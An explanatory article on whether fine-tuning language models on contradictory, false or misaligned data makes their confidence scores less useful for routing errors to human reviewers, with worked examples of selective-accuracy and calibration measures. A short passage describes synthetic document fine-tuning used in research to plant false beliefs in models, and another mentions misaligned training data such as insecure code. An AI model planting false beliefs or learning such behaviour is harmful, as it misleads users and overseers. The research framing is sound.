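# Whether fine-tuning on inconsistent data makes a model's confidence less informative

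## Confidence signals and the kinds of inconsistent training data

Companies that use language models often attach a confidence score to each answer. They send high-scoring answers straight to the customer and have a person check the low-scoring ones. This works only if wrong answers tend to get low scores.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes such a model on the company's own records to teach it the company's rules. Accuracy on the test questions stays the same, and the developer deploys the new model. Some weeks later, customers complain about wrong answers that no reviewer saw. The model now gives its wrong answers confidence scores as high as its right ones. The accuracy test could not have caught this, because accuracy does not depend on the confidence scores.

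*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of how further training affects confidence scores, points out that developers routinely fine-tune models. The software that computes these scores works with any model they choose. If fine-tuning makes the scores less informative, one possible cause is the training data. Records may contradict each other, be wrong, or show conduct that nobody would want a model to copy. To ask whether training on such data makes confidence less informative, one has to specify which confidence signal is meant, what it should be informative about, and what the data is inconsistent with.

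### Token probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to one. Software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, sets out:

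$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In an invented example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Sydney", 0.3 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Melbourne", assuming each name is a single token. The correct answer is Canberra, so the model's most probable answer is wrong.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.11.

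Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on an existing model, using pairs of prompts and target answers instead of raw text. Lambert explains that the loss function stays the same. However, the prompt tokens no longer count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. The batches are also smaller than in the first round of training, and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is typically ten to a hundred times lower.

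The loss measures only how well the model predicts the target answer, so fine-tuning trains the model toward a false target in the same way as a true one. No term in the loss rewards the model for being less confident where it is wrong. Any effect of fine-tuning on confidence is therefore a by-product, and because all answers share the same weights, it can also appear on questions that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

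### Six ways to read confidence from a model

A confidence signal is any number taken from a model as a sign of how likely its answer is to be right. Studies in this literature mostly use six such signals.

The simplest confidence signal is the token probability, such as 0.6 for "Sydney". For longer answers, one can multiply the token probabilities, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. The usual fix is a geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes as $\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ln p_i\right)$ for an answer of $m$ tokens. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a sequence probability of 0.36 and a length-normalised one of 0.6. However the probabilities are averaged, the result depends on the wording as well as the claim, a weakness that Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) stress in *Factual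 Confidence of LLMs*, a survey of these methods. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, of course" make the same claim but have different probabilities.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. In the Australian case it is about 0.90, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split and zero for complete certainty. High entropy means low confidence, so negative entropy serves as the confidence score. Entropy can differ even when the token probability is the same. If the model puts 0.6 on "Sydney", entropy is lower when the rest is all on "Canberra" than when it is scattered over a thousand towns. A popular variant, semantic entropy, samples whole answers, groups those that mean the same, and takes the entropy over the groups.

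Agreement between samples can be measured without the model's probabilities. If the model is asked a question ten times and answers "Sydney" seven times, the score is 0.7. When the answer is a single token and the software samples directly from the model's own distribution, this score is just a noisy estimate of the token's probability. It is more informative for longer answers, because it groups different wordings of the same claim. But all the samples come from the same weights, so a misconception in the weights will appear in every sample and produce full agreement on a wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this danger.

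*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt then repeats the question, adds the proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). A model that produced "Sydney" with probability 0.6 might give (A) a probability of only 0.35 when the second prompt proposes "Sydney". This can happen because the second prompt is different text and the training loss doesn't force the two probabilities to match.

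Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%". The model generates this number token by token like any other text, so it may have little to do with the underlying probabilities. Stated confidence is useful because many deployed systems hide the token probabilities, as *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and their users have no other measure of confidence. It may also be the signal that fine-tuning alters most directly, because target answers written in an assured tone could teach the model the tone along with the facts.

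A linear probe predicts whether the model's answer is right from its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Researchers record the activations for a large set of questions, label each question by whether the model got it right, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. For "Sydney", such a probe might output 0.25. This method requires the model's weights and labelled data. Because the probe is a separate classifier, accurate predictions show that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. What the probe measures also depends on the label. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, fit theirs to predict whether the model's sampled answers will differ from one another, rather than whether the answer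 is right. Some probes are not linear; Mahaut and colleagues use a small neural network. Fine-tuning shifts the activations, so a probe fitted beforehand may predict poorly afterwards even if the information survives. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to state whether anyone refitted the probe.

For the single answer "Sydney", the readings are 0.6 from the token, 0.7 from the samples, 0.35 from P(True), 90% stated in words and 0.25 from the probe. A rule that sends every answer below 0.5 to a reviewer would catch this error if it used P(True) or the probe, but not if it used any of the other three. These numbers are invented, but Ghosh and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues both warn against treating the signals as interchangeable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes stated and token-based confidence as "lossy readouts" of a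 richer internal representation. If that is right, fine-tuning could damage one readout and leave another intact, so we learn little from a finding that the model's confidence got worse unless we know which signal was measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the measurement procedure can also change which of two signals looks better, even when the answers are identical.

### Informativeness and calibration

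A confidence signal is informative if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, which many papers call discrimination. It is calibrated if its level matches the success rate, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A signal can have either property without the other, though people often conflate them.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a clear example of confidence that is calibrated but uninformative. A model answers a hundred questions, gets sixty right, and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use them to tell which forty answers are wrong.

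In the reverse case, suppose the model gives 0.99 to each of its sixty right answers and 0.95 to each of its forty wrong ones. Its average confidence is 97% and its accuracy is 60%, so its calibration is very poor. Yet every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and a reviewer who checks everything below 0.97 finds all the errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that inflating every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes the more general point that any rescaling that keeps the order does the same.

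The developer whose review queue stopped working could have either of two problems. If the queue takes answers that score below 0.8 and fine-tuning pushed every score above 0.9, the queue is empty, but raising the threshold restores it. If fine-tuning scrambled the order of the scores, no threshold or order-preserving rescaling will help. The two failures look alike from inside the company, but the second is much harder to fix.

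Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on the use, and the literature disagrees. Yona and colleagues put discrimination first, because filtering out errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* favors calibration, arguing that a ranking is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment than calibrated probabilities. A doctor weighing a 70% chance against the cost of a test needs the 70% to be accurate. For a review queue, the ranking matters more, and the natural measures are selective accuracy (accuracy on the answers the system keeps) and coverage (the share of answers it keeps).

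*Confident in a Confidence Score* uses the word "calibration" throughout, but it measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, which is informativeness in the sense above.

"Right" here means factually correct, not consistent with the fine-tuning data. The distinction matters only when some training answers are false, because a model can then be most confident in the false answers it has learned best.

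### Three kinds of inconsistent data

Contradictory labels are training examples that give different answers to the same or equivalent questions. Suppose a retailer extends its return window from 14 days to 30 and then fine-tunes a model on five years of support transcripts. Some transcripts answer "How long do I have to send this back?" with 14 days and others with 30. If the prompts are identical, the model cannot give both answers a probability near one. If customers phrased the question differently, the model can fit the training set by attaching 14 days to one phrasing and 30 to another, but it will then give customers inconsistent answers. If each prompt includes its date, the labels do not conflict, because the date shows which return window applied.

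Belief-contradicting data conflict with what the model believed before fine-tuning, where "believed" may mean only that the model gave the answer on nearly every sample. For example, a model that reliably dates the start of the French Revolution to 1789 might be fine-tuned on five hundred examples that all give 1799. Because the examples agree with each other, inspecting the file can't reveal the conflict; one has to query the model before training. If the model had never learned the date, the same file would add new, false information without contradicting a belief. Whether the new date replaces the old one inside the model or only in what it writes is a separate question.

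Misaligned data show behaviour that the developer does not want, such as answering medical questions with advice to ignore chest pain, or solving programming tasks with code that runs correctly but leaves a security hole. As the programming example shows, misaligned answers need not be false. They may also be entirely consistent with one another, but they conflict with the intended behaviour and usually with the earlier training that instilled it. The categories overlap, since a set of deliberate lies about well-known facts is both misaligned and belief-contradicting.

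### Coherent falsehood

False answers can also differ in whether they hang together, and this may matter more for confidence than how false they are.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built training sets that isolate the difference. One version takes paragraphs from Wikipedia and swaps each name for a random name of the same type, so that France might become Peru in one paragraph and Norway in the next. The other applies a single mapping everywhere: every France turns into Japan and every Paris into Tokyo. (He trained small models on these texts from scratch, which is not fine-tuning, but the construction carries over.)

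With random swaps, nothing a model learns from one paragraph tells it which false name the next will contain. Unless it memorises each case, the best it can do is spread its probability over many names, which gives low token probability, high entropy and samples that disagree. The single mapping can be learned, so a model can put a high probability on "Tokyo" and its samples will agree. The usual signals then don't distinguish it from a model that knows the answer. Krestnikov started from a more ambitious version of this idea, that training favours truth because random error takes more room to store, but he now presents that only as motivation, not as a mechanism he has measured.

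Whether false answers are coherent depends on the model being trained. Some of Krestnikov's false answers follow a fixed formula that proved too hard for his models to learn, so for those models they were no different from random answers. A coherent falsehood is therefore best defined as a set of false answers that all follow one rule or story that the model can learn.

The rule does not have to be a substitution table. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the method behind *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers plant a false fact by training on many invented documents that take it for granted. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes how a language model writes news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary around the false fact, and a filter discards incoherent or off-topic documents. The standard version then fine-tunes for one pass over 10,000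 documents. Because the training data consists of whole documents rather than prompts with target answers, this is not SFT in the strict sense.

It also matters whether the training set includes the correct information. Krestnikov's mixes contain the true paragraphs alongside the altered ones, so even his consistent mapping competes with the correct version. If the retailer's transcripts all predate the change, the model learns the 14-day rule without any contradiction and is likely to be confident in an answer that is now wrong. If the transcripts span the change, the old and new answers compete, and a low confidence score on that question could at least send it to a reviewer.

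## Selective accuracy, coverage and related measures

Sending low-scoring answers to a reviewer is an example of selective classification, also called selective prediction. The idea goes back at least to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern neural networks, building on a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. The measures from this work quantify how much the error rate falls when a system withholds its least confident answers, which depends on how informative the confidence is.

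### Definitions

Suppose a model answers $N$ test questions and attaches a confidence score $s_i$ to each answer. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The system keeps every answer that scores at least $\tau$ and withholds the others. Coverage is the share it keeps:

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]$$

Selective risk is the error rate among the kept answers:

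$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

Selective accuracy is $1 - R(\tau)$. Selective gain is selective accuracy minus the accuracy on all $N$ questions. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the kept answers are on average no more accurate than the withheld ones, and the selective gain is about zero.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as $\tau$ falls and coverage rises from near zero to 100%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits this curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot one for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. The classifier misclassifies about 29% of all the images, but only about 6% of the half it is most confident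 about.

The same paper condenses the curve into one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort the answers from most to least confident and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the top $k$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower AURC is better. Ordering answers at random gives an average AURC equal to the model's overall error rate, so an AURC of 0.15 is much better than random for a model that gets 40% of answers wrong, but no better than random for one that gets 15% wrong.

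### Ten answers before and after fine-tuning

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Listed from most to least confident, with 1 for a right answer, its results before fine-tuning are

1 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0

After fine-tuning they are

1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1

Accuracy on all ten questions is 60% both before and after fine-tuning. At 50% coverage, the system keeps the five answers with the highest confidence. Before fine-tuning, four of these are right, so selective accuracy is 80%, a selective gain of 20 points. After fine-tuning, only three are right, so selective accuracy is 60% and the selective gain is zero.

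AURC averages the error rate $R_k$ over every cut. Before fine-tuning, the ten values of $R_k$ are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, which average about 0.15. Afterwards they are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 2/6, 3/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 4/10, which average about 0.35. Random ordering would give 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no confidence cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Before fine-tuning, the right answer scores higher in 22 of them, so AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Afterwards, it scores higher in 13, so AUROC is 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

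### What the ranking measures reward

All three measures got worse in this example, but they don't always agree, mainly because AURC gives errors very unequal weight. A wrong answer in place $p$ counts towards every $R_k$ from $k = p$ onwards, so it adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=p}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$ to the total. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the general form of this weighting. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.29, one in second place 0.19 and one in last place 0.01. The wrong answer in second place therefore accounts for more than half of the AURC after fine-tuning.

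Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a defect. Two more invented orderings show why. The first, 0111111000, has one very confident error and is otherwise perfect, while the second, 1101100011, mixes correct and wrong answers throughout. The first has the better AUROC (0.75 against 0.58), but the second has the better AURC (0.29 against 0.36, where lower is better).

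Traub and colleagues compared two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, a ten-category image set, and found that AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC, because the other method made a few of its 446 errors with very high confidence. The images behind those errors included ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. In studies of inconsistent data, if the test questions come from the same unreliable source as the training examples, some "confident errors" will be mistakes in the answer key, and AURC penalises confident errors most.

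Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, consider the same weighting an advantage and build a training reward for language models on it. They argue that errors in very confident answers do the most damage because those answers stay in the kept set as the threshold rises. That seems right for a company that acts without review on only a model's few most confident answers. For the broader question of whether fine-tuning made confidence less informative, AUROC is easier to interpret because it weights every misordered pair equally.

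AUROC ignores accuracy, however, and a company cares about both. Traub and colleagues therefore propose generalized risk, which divides the number of kept errors by all the questions instead of by the kept ones:

$$G(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]$$

This is the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer nobody reviews. Averaging it over all coverages gives the AUGRC, which depends only on AUROC and the accuracy $a$:

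$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

In the ten-answer example, AUGRC rises from 0.10 to 0.19, where a perfect ordering would give 0.08 and a random one 0.20. When Traub and colleagues ranked thirteen confidence methods on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

Work on generated text often uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) uses a version in which an oracle replaces each rejected answer with the correct one, and a curve shows the error rate of the whole set as more answers go to the oracle. The PRR is the area between this curve and the random-rejection line, divided by the same area for a perfect ordering. A value of 1 means the ordering is perfect, 0 means it is random, and a negative value means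 that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

Since the oracle's answers are always right, the height of this curve is just the generalized risk. Substituting the AUGRC formula gives

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{(\text{AUROC}-\frac{1}{2})\,a(1-a)}{\frac{1}{2}\,a(1-a)} = 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1$$

So when answers are either right or wrong, Malinin and Gales's ratio contains the same information as AUROC. In the example, it falls from 0.83 to 0.08. The ratio becomes useful when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation or summarisation, where *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) points out that AUROC does not apply.

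Several later papers use the name PRR for different measures. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) leaves out the oracle's replacements and tracks the mean quality of the retained answers, which makes the random-rejection line flat instead of sloping. On the ten answers, this version falls from 0.87 to 0.19. *ReDAct* (2026) also uses retained quality but stops at 50% rejection so that heavy rejection can't inflate the result. This version falls from 0.71 to 0.01. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) continues to 100% rejection, so it has to assign a quality of one to the empty set. A PRR of 0.87 in one paper and 0.71 in another can therefore describe the same ranking.

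Even without such differences in convention, the size of a gain on one measure doesn't determine its size on another. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) tested a confidence signal that compares a model's direct answer to a complex question with the answer it reaches in steps. Adding this signal to agreement between samples raised the area under the accuracy curve (the counterpart of AURC, where higher is better) by 0.095 on the HotpotQA question set and 0.096 on the StrategyQA set. AUROC rose by 0.092 on HotpotQA and 0.164 on StrategyQA.

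### Raising every score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of calibration. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose the ten scores before fine-tuning are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, with the top five in one bin and the bottom five in another. Mean confidence equals accuracy in both bins, at 80% in the top bin and 40% in the bottom bin, so ECE is zero.

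If every score moves halfway towards 1, 0.90 becomes 0.95 and 0.30 becomes 0.65. The bin means rise to 0.90 and 0.70 while the accuracies stay at 80% and 40%, so ECE rises to 0.20. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the same five come first. Selective accuracy at 50% coverage therefore stays at 80%, AUROC at 0.92 and AURC at 0.15.

If the fine-tuned model assigns the same ten scores as the original but in the fine-tuned ordering, both bins have an accuracy of 60%. Their mean confidences are 0.80 and 0.40, so ECE is again 0.20.

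| Measure | Before | Scores raised, order kept | Order scrambled, scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy at 50% coverage | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| AURC | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| ECE (two bins) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.6 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Selective accuracy at a threshold of 0.6 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
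| Largest coverage with at least 80% accuracy | 70% | 70% | 10% |

ECE alone doesn't distinguish inflated confidence scores from scrambled ones. Neither does accuracy at the old threshold of 0.6, which drops from 80% to 60% in both cases. Raising the threshold to 0.8 restores accuracy when the scores are inflated, but when they are scrambled, no threshold that keeps more than one answer gives accuracy above 75%.

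### Fixing coverage, accuracy or the threshold

The last rows of the table measure something different from the second row, and papers differ in which measure they use. One can fix coverage and report accuracy on the remaining examples, or fix an accuracy target and report the largest coverage that meets it. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) call these Acc@Cov and Cov@Acc and report both in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*.

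Fine-tuning can change either figure without changing the other. Suppose it had turned 1111011000 into 1111000011. Four of the top five answers are still right, so selective accuracy at 50% coverage stays at 80%. But the largest coverage with at least 80% accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, because the next four answers are now wrong. If fine-tuning had instead moved the wrong answer from fifth to sixth place, selective accuracy at 50% coverage would have risen to 100%, and coverage at 80% accuracy would have stayed at 70%. A reader who knows only that fine-tuning left selective accuracy unchanged at one coverage can therefore infer little about the rest of the curve.

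Companies usually set a confidence threshold, which determines both selective accuracy and coverage. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method for choosing the threshold, the developer specifies a tolerable error rate. An algorithm then uses labelled examples to search for a threshold that keeps the selective risk below that rate with high probability. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 1% error, they kept 78.6% of the test images, and the error rate among those images was 0.92%.

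This guarantee holds for one model and one population of inputs. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the developer has to choose the threshold again on fresh labelled data. A before-and-after comparison at the old threshold reflects changes in both the level and the order of the scores. Holding coverage fixed and letting the threshold vary is a better test of informativeness.

Some papers use "coverage" to mean the share of responses that contain a valid answer, such as one of the letters A to D on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gives valid answers to 90 out of 100 questions and the system keeps the 45 most confident. Coverage is 90% in this sense but 45% in the selective sense, or 50% if the calculation excludes invalid responses. Fine-tuning often teaches a model the expected answer format, so the share of valid answers can rise with no change in how well confidence ranks them.

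### The gap to a perfect ordering

No ordering can give 100% selective accuracy at every coverage if the model gets four answers in ten wrong. The best possible curve, the oracle curve, accepts all the right answers first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write it as follows for a model with accuracy $a$ at coverage $c$:

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

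They call the distance between this curve and the model's own selective accuracy the selective-classification gap, $\Delta(c)$. In the ten-answer example, the oracle scores 100% at 50% coverage, so the gap grows from 20 points before fine-tuning to 40 afterwards. At 70% coverage, the oracle and the original model both score 6/7, so the original model's gap is zero. The fine-tuned model scores 4/7, a gap of 29 points.

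Averaging the gap over all coverages gives what Geifman and colleagues call excess AURC: a model's AURC minus the AURC of the best ordering in hindsight, which is 0.11 here. Excess AURC rises from 0.04 to 0.23. (It was meant to remove the influence of accuracy, but does so only in part.)

To explain where the gap comes from, Rabanser and Papernot bound it by a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

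The Bayes term covers questions whose correct label nobody could predict with certainty from the input. The approximation term covers how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor on the questions it keeps. The ranking term covers the loss from keeping the wrong questions. The statistical term reflects the finite test set, and the last term covers imperfect training and any difference between the training and test populations.

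Sampling error in selective accuracy is easy to underestimate because it depends only on the number of questions answered. With 500 test questions and 50% coverage, selective accuracy is computed from 250 answers. If 80% of those are correct, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a two-point drop after fine-tuning could easily be due to chance.

The inequality is an upper bound, so its terms need not add up to the gap, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. Their formula for the approximation term also seems to contain an error. It compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of the label "1", so it is zero for any model that always answers "1", however often that answer is wrong. Suppose the right label is "1" with probability 0.4 on every question and the model always answers "1". At 40% coverage the gap is 60 points, but the Bayes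 term is 40 points and the approximation and ranking terms are zero.

The ranking term itself doesn't have this problem. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to question $x$ is right. Let $A_c$ be the set of questions the system keeps at coverage $c$, and let $A_c^{*}$ be the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(x) \mid x \in A_c^{*}] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(x) \mid x \in A_c]$$

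The second expectation is the model's selective accuracy. It follows that the gap splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta(c) = \Bigl(\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta(x) \mid x \in A_c^{*}]\Bigr) + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)$$

The term in brackets is the gap from the oracle that remains even under the best ordering by $\eta$, because the oracle ordering uses whether each uncertain answer was correct, whereas $\eta$ is only the probability that it was.

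Suppose a model samples its answers and has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 60%. At 50% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 100%. A confidence score that keeps exactly the easy half gets 90%, and one unrelated to difficulty gets 60%. The unrelated score is 40 points below the oracle, of which 10 are unavoidable and 30 are ranking error.

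Now suppose fine-tuning gives the model a 60% chance of being right on every question. Selective accuracy at 50% coverage is again 60% and the gap is again 40 points, but the ranking error is zero because no question is harder than any other. The two models have the same risk-coverage curve, even though a better confidence signal would help only the first.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest distinguishing such cases by training a separate predictor to guess whether the model's answer is right. A linear probe on the model's activations is one such predictor. If the predictor does better than the model's own confidence, some ranking error can still be removed. If it does no better, the result is less conclusive, since a stronger predictor might have succeeded.

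If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and the answer key is fixed, then $\eta$ is either 0 or 1 for every question. The unavoidable part of the gap disappears, so the whole gap counts as ranking error by definition, whether or not anyone could build a score good enough to close it.

### Why rescaling cannot repair the ranking

Suppose a developer replaces each score $s$ with $f(s)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing. Then $f(s_i) > f(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$, so the answers stay in the same order and the kept set $A_c$ is unchanged at every coverage. The ranking term depends on the score only through $A_c$, so it cannot change. Selective accuracy at fixed coverage, AURC, AUROC and every version of the PRR also stay the same.

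In the ten-answer example, lowering the inflated scores to undo the inflation would bring ECE back to zero. But any increasing function would keep the scrambled model's scores in the same order, so its second-ranked answer, which is wrong, would stay above its third, which is right.

Two qualifications apply. First, if $f$ has flat stretches, it gives the same score to answers that had different ones, and the system has to choose among them at random. Histogram binning, a calibration method, does this by replacing every score in a bin with one value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification because it destroys the order within each bin, though ties could help where that order was worse than random. Second, $f$ must act on the confidence score alone. Temperature scaling acts on the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, so it can reorder answers slightly.

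Experiments on image classifiers support this. Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the selective-classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can change how answers are ranked. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

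The same property makes the ranking measures suitable for comparing models before and after further training. In *Less Data Approximates More*, a study of training methods for cybersecurity and finance, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) require that a model be more accurate on its most confident answers than overall, and that its accuracy keep rising as less confident answers are dropped. They note that rescaling confidence cannot affect this test, so a training method that only makes a model sound surer of everything does not change the result. The original ordering of the ten answers nearly passes, with accuracy dipping only when the error in fifth place is added. The fine-tuned ordering fails because its accuracy is 60% on all ten answers, still 60% on the top five, and 50% on the top two.

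## What theory predicts when training labels conflict

Selective accuracy and AUROC depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so conflicting labels make confidence less informative only if they change that order. An idealised model, trained on unlimited data to the minimum of its loss, shows when this should happen.

### Cross-entropy training reproduces label frequencies

Suppose a training set contains the same question many times. A share $q$ of the copies have the label A and the rest have the label B. If the model gives A a probability of $p$ and B a probability of $1-p$, its average loss is

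$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which is zero when $q(1-p) = (1-q)p$, that is, when $p = q$. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. If 70% of the copies say A and 30% say B, the ideal model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Its average loss is then 0.61. At $p = 0.9$ the loss would be 0.76, and at $p = 0.99$ it would be 1.39, because every copy labelled B would cost 4.6.

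With $K$ options, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when every $p_k$ equals $q_k$ and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses the property to show that the true label probabilities are the only minimiser. For an answer of several tokens, the same argument applies to each token in turn.

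Real models come fairly close in some settings. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would give the right answer half of the probability it places on the candidate answers. At 86 million parameters, the right answer got 59.0% when the wrong answers were random errors and 48.8% when they followed one false rule. So the match was close for the false rule, with a modest lean towards the truth for random errors. (These figures are shares of probability and don't show how well confidence ranks answers.)

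In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve models on prompts that ask for a random number from a stated distribution. One of their two methods was ordinary cross-entropy training on numbers drawn from that distribution. Both methods cut the distance between the models' samples and the target distribution by a median factor of two to four.

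### Uniform noise shrinks the gaps but keeps the order

Let $p$ be the probability of an option under clean labels. Now replace a share $r$ of the labels, chosen at random, with one of the other $K-1$ options, also chosen at random. The option can appear as a label in two ways. It was the original label and survived, which has probability $p(1-r)$, or another option was the original label and this one replaced it, which has probability $(1-p)\frac{r}{K-1}$. Adding the two gives

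$$p' = p\left(1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}\right) + \frac{r}{K-1}$$

With four options and 40% noise, $p' = 0.467p + 0.133$, so a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.577 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.413.

The same increasing linear function transforms the probability of every option on every question, so the most probable answer and the order of the questions stay the same. The gap between the two questions shrinks from 0.35 to 0.163. Judged against clean labels, the model is badly underconfident, because it assigns 0.577 to an answer that is right 95% of the time. A company with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would send everything to a reviewer, since even a question with unanimous clean labels only reaches 0.6. But AUROC and selective accuracy at fixed coverage don't change, and anyone who knows $r$ can recover the original probabilities by inverting the formula.

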